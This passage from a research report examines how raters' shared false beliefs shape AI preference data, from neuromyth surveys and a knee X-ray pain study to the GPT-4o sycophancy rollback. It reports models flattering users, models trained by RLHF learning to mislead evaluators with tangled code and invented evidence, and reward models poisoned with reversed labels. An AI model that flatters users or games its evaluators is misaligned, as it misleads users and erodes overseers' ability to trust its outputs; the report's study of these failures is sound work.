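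Around 95% of the same people accepted that a person can develop false memories of non-traumatic events, and about as many knew that suggestion can influence memory. But they seem not to have applied this knowledge to memories that surface in therapy. A developer who tested annotators with general questions about suggestion would have passed nearly all of them without learning what they believed about repression.

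Erens and colleagues did not survey the public, so their results can't show whether working in child protection makes these beliefs more or less common. Participants also had to agree or disagree and could not answer "I don't know". The correct answers came from memory researchers, not child-protection workers, so the beliefs were checked against knowledge from outside the participants' own field.

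### Beliefs about the brain

In *Dispelling the Myth*, Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017) asked Americans whether statements about the brain and learning were true or false. They compared the answers of 3,045 members of the public, 598 educators and 234 people who had taken many university courses on the brain. The table shows how many in each group believed some common myths.

| Myth | Public | Educators | Many neuroscience courses |
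|---|---|---|---|
| People learn better in their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory | 93% | 76% | 78% |
| Seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia | 76% | 59% | 50% |
| Being "left-brained" or "right-brained" helps explain differences in learning | 64% | 49% | 32% |
| We use only 10% of our brain | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Average for seven myths | 68% | 56% | 46% |

People who had taken many neuroscience courses were much less likely to believe the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, but they did no better than educators on the learning-styles myth. Macdonald and colleagues point out that the learning-styles and dyslexia myths are closer to education than to neuroscience. However, most educators believed the learning-styles myth too, even though teaching is their field.

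All the participants had chosen to take an online survey, and everyone in the "public" group had at least some college education, so the true gap between educators and the rest of the population could be larger or smaller. People who take many neuroscience courses may also have been more sceptical to begin with.

The next table shows how these beliefs could affect preference data, assuming that raters who believe a false claim prefer an answer that repeats it and all other raters prefer the answer that denies it.

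| False claim | Raters | Share who accept it | True answer's score advantage | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people's skin is thicker | Laypeople | 58% | −0.32 | 38% |
| | Residents | 25% | +1.10 | 84% |
| Trauma is often repressed | Social workers | 88% | −1.99 | 4% |
| | Behavioural scientists | 67% | −0.71 | 25% |
| Matching learning styles helps | Public | 93% | −2.59 | 1% |
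| | Educators | 76% | −1.15 | 15% |

The more highly trained group improves the data in all three cases, but the reward model scores the true answer higher than the false one only for the claim about skin. For repression and learning styles, experts reduce the error without reversing it, and a majority vote makes the remaining error worse. A developer who saw only the improvement might conclude that the experts had solved the problem.

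Testing annotators' general knowledge may not identify those who reject a myth. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of research on these beliefs, reports that practising teachers who know more correct facts about the brain tend to believe more myths, while trainee teachers usually show the opposite pattern. Practising teachers who are interested in the brain may pick up facts and myths from the same popular sources, or those who already believe the myths may look for more information. Either way, a general quiz on the brain could select the wrong teachers for a task about learning styles.

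A course might not do much to correct annotators' false beliefs. In *Effect of a Science of Learning Course on Beliefs in Neuromyths*, students who took the course learned more neuroscience, but their belief in most myths hardly changed. Belief that left- or right-brain dominance explains differences between learners fell by only 3%. Annotators might need instructions that name specific myths and explain the evidence against them.

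### How often established practices turn out to be wrong

Surveys like these start with claims that researchers already consider false, so they can't show how much of a profession's knowledge is wrong. Clinical trials, however, sometimes test treatments that doctors already use. For example, doctors routinely used stents to open narrowed heart arteries in patients with stable disease, until a 2007 trial found that this prevented no more deaths or heart attacks than drug treatment alone. Researchers call such a result a medical reversal.

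*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive. In 2019, Herrera-Perez and colleagues examined 3,017 randomised trials from three leading journals and identified 396 reversals (13%).

The two percentages differ largely because the second review's figure is a share of all trials, including those of new treatments. Prasad and colleagues found 1,344 articles on medical practices, old or new, and their 146 reversals are 11% of those.

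Neither review shows that 40% of what doctors do is wrong, because researchers rarely spend money testing a practice that nobody doubts, such as giving insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Suppose 100 of doctors' 1,000 practices don't work, and researchers test 30 of those but only 45 of the 900 that do. Then 30 of the 75 trials, or 40%, will end in a reversal, although only 10% of all practices are wrong. Leading journals may raise the figure further by favouring surprising results.

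The true share could also be higher than a review suggests in areas where nobody has thought to run a trial. Counting practices also doesn't measure how many answers to patients' chatbot questions are affected, since one mistaken belief about a common illness could affect more answers than dozens about rare diseases.

Reversals are still useful for testing annotators. A developer could show doctors pairs of answers, one of which recommends a practice that trials have since contradicted, and count how many doctors choose it. This would show how quickly new evidence reaches annotators and which specialties lag. It would not detect false beliefs that no trial has yet challenged.

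## Knee X-rays: a model trained on patients' pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Clinical trials can show that an accepted treatment fails, but they don't reveal what doctors never measure. Knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint's cartilage and bone deteriorate, is an example. Doctors grade its severity from an X-ray, but Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade.

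Many researchers concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress or social isolation. *Psychosocial and demographic factors influencing pain scores of patients with knee osteoarthritis* (2018) starts from the premise that such factors may influence the pain patients report, because that pain often doesn't match their X-rays. The explanation affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy can help a damaged knee but won't relieve stress.

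The reasoning rests on the assumption that the grade captures every source of pain in the knee. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption by training a neural network to predict patients' pain directly from their X-rays.

### The Kellgren–Lawrence grade

*Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (Kellgren and Lawrence, 1957) introduced the grade that doctors still use. The grade depends mainly on bony spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the space between the bones. The table paraphrases the original criteria, as given in *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis*.

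| Grade | What the X-ray shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No narrowing or other changes |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing, possibly small spurs |
| 2 | Definite spurs, possibly narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some hardening, possibly misshapen bone ends |
| 4 | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe hardening, clearly misshapen bone ends |

Pierson and colleagues write that Kellgren and Lawrence developed the grade in white British populations. *Omega-3 Supplementation and Its Effects on Osteoarthritis*, a review, specifies that they studied coal miners in north-west England. A grade based on such a narrow group could miss kinds of damage that matter more in other people.

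The grade still has some use outside that group, although it is incomplete. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* found that it was strongly associated with pain across five racial and ethnic populations.

### Training on reported pain

Pierson and colleagues used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Radiologists had graded the X-rays, and patients had answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully. Their answers gave a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain). The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit.

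The network had already learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Pierson and colleagues retrained part of it on X-rays from 2,877 patients, minimising

loss = (reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (recorded feature − predicted feature)².

The second term, weighted by λ, covers the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists recorded. This term steered the network towards medically relevant parts of the image, so the radiologists' labels still helped in training. But the main target was the patient's pain, and the network's only input was the X-ray, without the patient's race or income.

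Pierson and colleagues tested the average prediction of five such networks on the other 1,295 patients, 16% of whom were Black. To measure how much of the racial gap each severity measure explained, they fitted

pain score = a + b × (1 if Black, 0 otherwise) + c × severity.

Here b is the difference in pain scores between Black and other patients whose knees have the same severity. Without adjusting for severity, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse. The next table shows how the difference changed when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' grade or the network's score.

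| Severity measure | Racial gap left, in points | Share of racial gap explained | Share of income gap explained | Share of education gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network's score | 6.1 | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The 95% confidence interval for the network's 43% runs from 33% to 56%. For the 22% of observations with an MRI scan, radiologists' more detailed readings of cartilage, bone and meniscus explained only 2% of the racial gap, while the network's score, from X-rays alone, explained 52%.

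### What copying radiologists would have achieved

Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade, to check that it could learn their scheme. It learned the scheme well, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grade. But even a perfect copy would have explained only 9% of the racial gap, the same share as the radiologists' own grades. Similarly, in *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation*, a study of 359 older people in Hertfordshire, a network's grades identified women with pain about as well as clinicians' grades did.

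Hiring more radiologists would have helped only slightly. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (2026), which still calls the grade the gold standard, cites agreement between readers of 0.56 to 0.80. If this figure is the share of variation in grades that comes from the knees rather than from random reading errors, those errors reduce the share of the gap that the grade explains by the same factor. Removing all of them would raise that share from 9% to at most 9 / 0.56, or about 16%. Adjudication would face the same limit if the radiologists kept to the same grading scheme.

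Expert feedback on a model's answers has the same weakness when experts judge by a scheme that omits something important. If two answers differ only in that omitted quality, experts would prefer each about half the time, so the reward model would learn a score gap of zero. Adding experts who use the same scheme would only make that estimate more precise. To reward the better answer, the developer needs information from outside the scheme, which the patients' pain reports provided here.

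This differs from a false belief, such as the clinicians' link between unusual eyes and suspiciousness. A radiologist who gives a knee grade 1 may be describing its spurs and joint space correctly. The mistake is treating a low grade as proof that nothing in the knee can explain the pain.

That mistake could still affect patients. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that considers a knee for replacement surgery if the patient has severe pain and the grade is at least 3. 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When the researchers replaced the grade with the network's score, keeping the number of knees classed as severe the same, 22% qualified. Formal guidelines, however, require some damage on the X-ray but no particular grade, and nobody has shown that the newly eligible patients would benefit from surgery.

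### Knee damage or signs of race

Jure Leskovec, one of the study's authors, said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), "The pain is in the knee." The paper's claims are more cautious. More than half of the racial gap in pain remained after the researchers accounted for the network's score, and they could not identify which features of the knee the network was using.

A network can also predict pain from an X-ray without finding its cause. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on such shortcuts, cites models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Race is a more worrying possible shortcut here. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help improve racial disparities in healthcare?*, AI models can recognise a patient's race in medical images even though radiologists can't. A network that did so could predict more pain for Black patients because they report more, which would shrink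 the unexplained gap without the network finding any extra damage.

Pierson and colleagues found that the score predicted pain better than the grade did both among Black patients and among other patients, so race can't account for all of the score's accuracy. But race could still account for part of the 43%.

In a more informative experiment, they trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large datasets that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. Pierson and colleagues take this difference as evidence for the value of diverse data, and the networks may have learned to detect kinds of damage that were rarer in other patients. But they may also have learned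 to recognise race. The 20% is therefore better evidence of overlooked knee damage than the full 43%, although the network trained without Black patients could still have used other traits visible in the image, such as signs of body weight.

### Pain reports as labels

Doctors' false beliefs about race can affect how they rate a Black patient's pain, and using patients' own reports avoids this source of bias. But the reports have their own biases. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* notes that mood, expectations, past experience and social surroundings all affect how people respond to pain. If one group gives higher ratings for the same sensation, a network trained on those ratings can learn that difference, which could then be mistaken for a difference in the knees themselves.

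Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing two knees of the same person. The person's mood and way of using a pain scale affect the ratings of both knees, so they can't explain why one hurts more. *Absence of pain in subjects with advanced radiographic knee osteoarthritis* describes a study that made this comparison using radiologists' grades and found that the more painful knee tended to have the worse grade. The same test would show whether the network's score identifies the more painful knee better than the grade does.

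Pain scores are also noisy. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) note in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* that for people of this age, a change of less than about 20 points on the scale can't be distinguished from measurement error. That threshold is nearly twice the racial gap. Random noise matters less when comparing group averages than when deciding about one patient. The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade. Its typical error would be about 8% smaller than the error from guessing the average score for every knee.

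### Follow-up work to 2026

Hill and colleagues, a separate team at Dartmouth, trained a similar network on the same American data, and it accounted for 14% of the variation in pain. Of 3,668 test X-rays with grade 0, 710 came from patients who reported substantial pain, and the network identified 404 of those. This supports the claim that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade omits. But the paper doesn't report how many of the other grade 0 knees the network wrongly flagged. In a test with a slightly different pain threshold, the network caught 62% of painful knees and wrongly flagged 39% of the others. Hill and colleagues didn't examine racial gaps.

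Testing the original result properly requires patients from elsewhere. Pierson and colleagues partly did this by training the network on four of the study's five sites and testing it on the fifth. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. But all five sites followed the same research protocol, and practices vary more between most hospitals.

*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that would allow a stricter test. It contains X-rays of 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, from four hospitals, along with pain ratings from 0 to 10. Knee pain averaged 4.7 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients.

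*Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction* (Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used part of this collection to compare four ways of predicting pain. The predictions were off by about two points on average, with similar errors across racial groups. The paper did not report how much of the racial gap the predictions explained, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 43%.

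Research on how knee osteoarthritis progresses also relies heavily on one source of data. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of 33 studies published up to 2026, found that 97% trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% tested them on outside data.

### Choosing an outcome

An outcome label can carry over the inequalities a developer hoped to avoid. The same review found that models predicted knee surgery better than worsening pain or joint damage, but whether a patient has surgery depends partly on access to care. In Pierson and colleagues' data, Black patients had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than other patients, despite greater pain. A model trained to predict surgery could therefore learn to rate Black patients as needing it less. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*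 mentions a similar problem with health costs, which can make Black patients look healthier if hospitals spend less on treating them.

Good outcome data is also harder to collect than expert opinions. According to National Academies slides about the knee study, every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with patients' pain are much harder to find.

A developer can get an outcome label for a language model's answer when someone can check the result directly, whatever the user decides to do. For example, if a user asks for a program that removes duplicate addresses from a list, the developer can run it on lists whose duplicates are known. This shows whether the program worked on those lists, regardless of what programmers think of the code.

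No such label exists when a patient asks a chatbot whether to have a knee replaced. If one answer recommends surgery and another exercise, the patient can follow only one. A year later, the patient can report how much the knee hurts, but not how much it would have hurt after the other treatment. A randomised trial can compare average results for similar patients, which gives the developer evidence about such answers, but it can't show which answer was right for this patient. Asking the patient to rate the answer straight away would measure only whether it was persuasive.

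## What training does with errors that raters share

A rater may prefer an answer because it agrees with a user's false belief. Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested how often crowd workers and the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred such an answer to a truthful correction.

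They collected 266 misconceptions from a test of common false beliefs, a podcast about health fads and GPT-4. In each test item, a user states one of them and asks for a comment. Sharma and colleagues prepared three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- an explained correction, a paragraph on why the claim is false
- a sycophantic answer, a paragraph arguing that the claim is true

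The sycophantic answers came from a model told to deceive people subtly. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The paper describes no such selection for the explained corrections, so the false answers had an advantage.

Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. That is partly defensible, since such a correction doesn't help much. The model usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest of eight levels of misconception, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

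Five crowd workers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging replies to somebody else, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. Either they believed the misconception or they couldn't find the flaw in a good argument for it.

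"Harder" here means that Claude 2 assigned the claim a higher probability of being true, which is a rough guide to what people believe. The claim that people learn faster in their preferred learning style is at level three of eight. Claude 2 gave it less than a 1% chance of being true, yet most of the public and most educators accepted a similar claim in Macdonald and colleagues' survey. Sharma and colleagues also warn that some of the claims they list as misconceptions may be true. The hardest level includes the claim that processed and junk food have made human diets worse, which some nutrition researchers would defend.

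Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among many answers, as a developer might. The answers came from the model they had told to deceive people, which still occasionally answered truthfully. For about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, at least one of its 4,096 answers was truthful, so a perfect judge would have picked a truthful answer that often. Claude 2's reward model did so for only about 25%. For roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, then, it scored a false answer above every truthful one available.

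### Whether ordinary preference data rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues wrote their false answers to be convincing, so they also looked at 15,000 ordinary comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowd workers' choices. They used GPT-4 to label 23 features of each pair and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature mattered. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer won, although even the largest effects were only about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

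However, agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. The last column of the table covers false claims about morals or relationships, where agreement does the most obvious harm. It gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

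| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions and clearly favoured answers that took their side. The datasets also used different questions and models, so whether raters were judging answers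 to their own questions may not explain the whole difference.

### Why optimisation magnifies what raters get wrong

Training can amplify a small bias in the labels, because it rewards the model for raising its score. The usual version of RLHF also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty, ideal training would multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

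For a question with one true and one false answer, this has a simple consequence. If a share p of raters prefers the true answer, the Bradley–Terry rule gives it a reward advantage of ln(p/(1−p)), so training multiplies the odds of the false answer by

((1 − p) / p)^(1/β).

With β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the false answer by the raters' odds of preferring it. With β = 0.5, a weaker penalty, training multiplies the model's odds by the square of the raters' odds. The next table applies this to the made-up rater pools from the start of the report, for a model that gives the false answer 10% of the time before training.

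| Kind of item | Raters | Share preferring the true answer | False answers after training, β = 1 | False answers after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay misconception | Lay | 0.4 | 14% | 20% |
| Lay misconception | Experts | 0.8 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Field-wide false belief | Lay | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Field-wide false belief | Experts | 0.1 | 50% | 90% |

Stronger optimisation increases both the benefit and the harm of using experts. Their labels nearly eliminate the false answer on the lay misconception, but they reduce the model's accuracy from 90% to 10% on the field-wide false belief. Real training never follows the formula exactly, but it shifts the model's answers in the same direction.

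Errors that raters fail to notice cause a different problem, because training rewards the wrong answers as much as correct ones. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem once in 100 attempts. Another nine attempts are wrong but pass the rater's usual checks, and the other 90 fail them. The rater gives all ten passing programs the same reward. If training makes the model write only programs like those ten, the rater's approval rises from 10% to 100%, while the share of correct programs rises from 1% to 10%.

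A better rater reduces the problem but does not remove it. If an expert would reject eight of the nine faulty programs, half of the programs would still be wrong after training. The expert would approve every program, right or wrong, because training would have removed every kind of mistake the expert can recognise. The same applies to a pool of experts who all learned to check the same things.

### Programs that pass an evaluator's tests

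*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this happening with evaluators who had relevant skills. Ten students, mainly in computer science and electronic engineering, judged whether programs were correct. All were experienced in Python, and some had entered programming competitions. Wen and colleagues started with 20 people and dropped those who cheated or were careless. The evaluators had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

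In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of about 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, of which there were 34 on average. The two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between pairs of evaluators, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

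For a second task, on reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long, with the help of an argument written by the model. The researchers trained the model with two rewards, one learned from Chatbot Arena votes and the other from people's verdicts on arguments for this task. In the table, "false approvals" are the wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counted on items the model got wrong both before and after training.

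| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluation errors, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the third, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. The raters whose judgments trained that reward model had no time limit, so the extra time did not prevent the problem.

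The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more mistakes. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the evaluator caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

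Although nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone, training had also made its programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied more on their tests. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In the reading task, it became better at inventing evidence and sticking to one line of argument.

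Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models got more answers right, and false approvals rose much less. This supports the explanation that false approvals rose because the reward differed from the truth, rather than because of training in general.

The experiment provides less evidence about senior experts, because Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators with different levels of skill and used small models of about 7 billion parameters. A professional programmer given an afternoon would probably catch many of the faults that a student missed in ten minutes. But a developer who trained a model on that programmer's verdicts would still reward faults in whatever the programmer habitually left untested, and a current model is far more capable of finding those gaps.

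### Surface cues in reward models

A reward model can also rely on a cue more heavily than the people who trained it do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, they used 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the cue while changing as little else as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people.

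Across the five cues, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. People slightly preferred answers with less of a cue (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured answers with more (+0.36). The models' choices conflicted with people's more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but much less often for lists, which people also liked. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but language models used as judges chose them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

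Part of the explanation may be that scoring turns raters' slight preference into a consistent one. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this tendency would add only ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18, to the score of an answer with jargon. But if two answers are otherwise identical, the one with jargon will always score higher. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring answer therefore consistently selects for jargon.

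Expert annotators may see through needless technical language, or they may barely notice it because jargon is normal in their own writing. If even a small majority of their choices favour it, optimisation can turn that slight preference into a strong habit in the model.

A developer who knows about a cue can correct for it without hiring new raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated cue was marked as worse. This reduced conflicts with human choices from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on a standard benchmark about the same. A developer could correct a misconception in the same way, but would first have to know that it was one.

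Automated judges can add their own bias when given well-meant instructions. In another of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments, a language model graded a small model's answers using criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the small model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

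### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but said that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a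 test that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Staff who specialised in model behaviour also spent time talking to it. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their suspicion.

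OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these vague doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases, even when user tests look good.

The testers were experts in how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, not in medicine or law, but this is still one of the few public cases where experts and ordinary users judged the same model and the company had to decide between them. The experts noticed something that the users' ratings did not reveal. The episode is limited evidence, though, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, and "slightly off" would have been a weak warning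 if they had doubts about most updates.

The experts also had little influence on what the model learned, because they tried the model after training, whereas users' ratings were part of the reward. A developer who hires experts only for a final check relies on them to find faults that optimisation has already made harder to notice.

### A thousand labels that all point the wrong way

The errors described so far affected answers similar to the ones that raters misjudged. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether bad labels in one subject could also affect a reward model's scores in others. They further trained two leading open reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, each on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or personal finance. In every pair, they labeled the harmful answer as better.

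The harmful answers were plausible. In one pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure during a fever. Both answers correctly say that the fever probably caused the seizure. The sound answer says that a doctor must see the child that day to rule out a more serious cause, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital. Puri and Prakash matched the answers for length and hedging so that the model couldn't tell them apart by style alone.

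They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight subjects, written by a different language model. The reward model built on Llama had originally scored the sound answer higher in every pair. After medical training, it scored the harmful answer higher in an average of 86.0% of pairs from the seven other subjects. After financial training, the average was 97.3%. Medical training reversed the model's preference in only 55% of pairs about relationships but in all pairs about home safety.

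A standard test would hardly have detected this. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the altered models scored 78.5% and 79.0%, compared with 83.8% before. Both still scored higher than the other, unaltered reward model, which scored 77.9%. Scores on the benchmark's safety questions fell further, by 11.0 points for the medical version and 6.6 for the financial one, but the models still got most of them right. The harmful preference was also weaker on broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these questions, the medical version favoured the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs and the financial version in 36.9%.

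Any intensive training on a narrow topic might damage a reward model, so for comparison Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. The procedure was otherwise identical. This copy favoured harmful answers in only 9.5% of the test pairs.

The comparison also helps explain how the reversal happens. Politeness training shrank the sound answers' average lead from 37.1 points to 3.0, but they stayed ahead. Harmful training brought the scores together in much the same way, but the harmful answers ended up ahead, by 2.6 points after medical training and 3.6 after financial training. After 10 of the 63 steps of harmful training, most of the shrinking had happened and sound answers still scored higher. Narrow training therefore seems to push the scores close together whatever its content, and the labels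 then determine which answer scores higher. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the shrinking is necessary for the reversal.

The 9.5% is notable because the original figure was zero. The polite answers tended to be less specific than the others and often left out possible causes of a symptom. The harmful answers in the test were also the more reassuring ones. Rewarding reassurance may have raised the scores of some bad advice even though every answer in the training data was sound. When Puri and Prakash retrained all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, the figure was about 19.4%.

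### Why honest mistakes are a weaker dose

Puri and Prakash reversed every label, so the only thing all the winning answers had in common was that they were harmful. No group of annotators makes mistakes like these. Honest raters label most pairs correctly, and those labels counteract the wrong ones. If 10% of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, the sound answer's learned score is 2.20 higher than the harmful one's. That gap falls to 1.10 when 25% are wrong and reaches zero only when half are. When all of them are wrong, no finite gap fits the labels perfectly, so each further step of training raises the harmful answer's score.

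Real preference data contains a lot of scattered error. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the labels in HH-RLHF against eight highly rated reward models. For 7.1% of the labels, none of the eight agreed with the human choice, and for another 18.7%, only one to three did. The researchers then had three people relabel a small sample. Among the cases where no reward model agreed with the original label and the three people also overturned it, 64% were plain mistakes, such as preferring a reply that ignored the question. The rest involved issues such as personal taste or a choice between two bad answers.

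These errors make the trained model worse. Yeh and colleagues trained one model on a cleaned version of the data and another on the original, and GPT-4 judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the other in up to 77% of comparisons. But developers have trained usable assistants on the original data, which would be hard to explain if the doubtful labels, a quarter of the total, had the same effect as 1,000 uniformly harmful ones.

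A false belief held by a whole profession falls between these two cases. The experts' labels would be consistently wrong on one topic and mostly right on the topics around it. The answers they prefer would all agree with the profession's textbooks, and a reward model that learns to favour such answers will usually be right. The model would still learn the false belief, but it would be unlikely to develop a general preference for harmful advice. The danger would be greater if a developer trained a reward model on a small, narrow dataset dominated by the mistaken topic.

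That reasoning is untested. Puri and Prakash did not vary the share of reversed labels, so their results can't show how many are needed. They also altered only two reward models, both from the same developer, and did not use either to train a language model.

### The missing comparison

The most direct test of what experts change would be to train one reward model on experts' labels and another on crowd workers' labels of the same items. A literature search found no study that did this. Wen and colleagues changed the reward but not the skill of the raters, and the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared differ in their questions as well as their raters.

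MultiPref already contains the data for such a study. Experts and crowd workers judged the same comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues released their individual labels, whereas earlier versions gave only the combined ones. Kaufmann and colleagues report that each rater also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. A researcher could therefore train on the truthfulness judgments alone and set aside many differences of taste. Kaufmann and colleagues tested their reward models against a majority vote of all the annotators, which combines expert and crowd judgments.

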